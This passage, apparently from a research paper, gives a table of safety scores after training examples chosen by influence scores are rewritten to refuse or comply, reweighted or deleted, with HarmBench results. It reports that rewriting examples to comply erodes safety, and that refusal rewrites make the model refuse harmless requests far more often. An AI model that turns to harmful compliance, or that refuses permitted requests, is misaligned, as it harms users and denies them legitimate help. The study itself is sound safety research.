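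| Change to the examples | Rated most helpful | Rated most harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |

The influence scores helped to choose which examples to rewrite as refusals, but rewriting random examples to comply did nearly as much damage as rewriting those rated most helpful. On another benchmark, HarmBench, the chosen examples made a clear difference: the score was 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random ones. Rewriting the most helpful examples as refusals also made the model refuse harmless requests more often, and its score on a test for this problem fell from 0.516 to 0.252.
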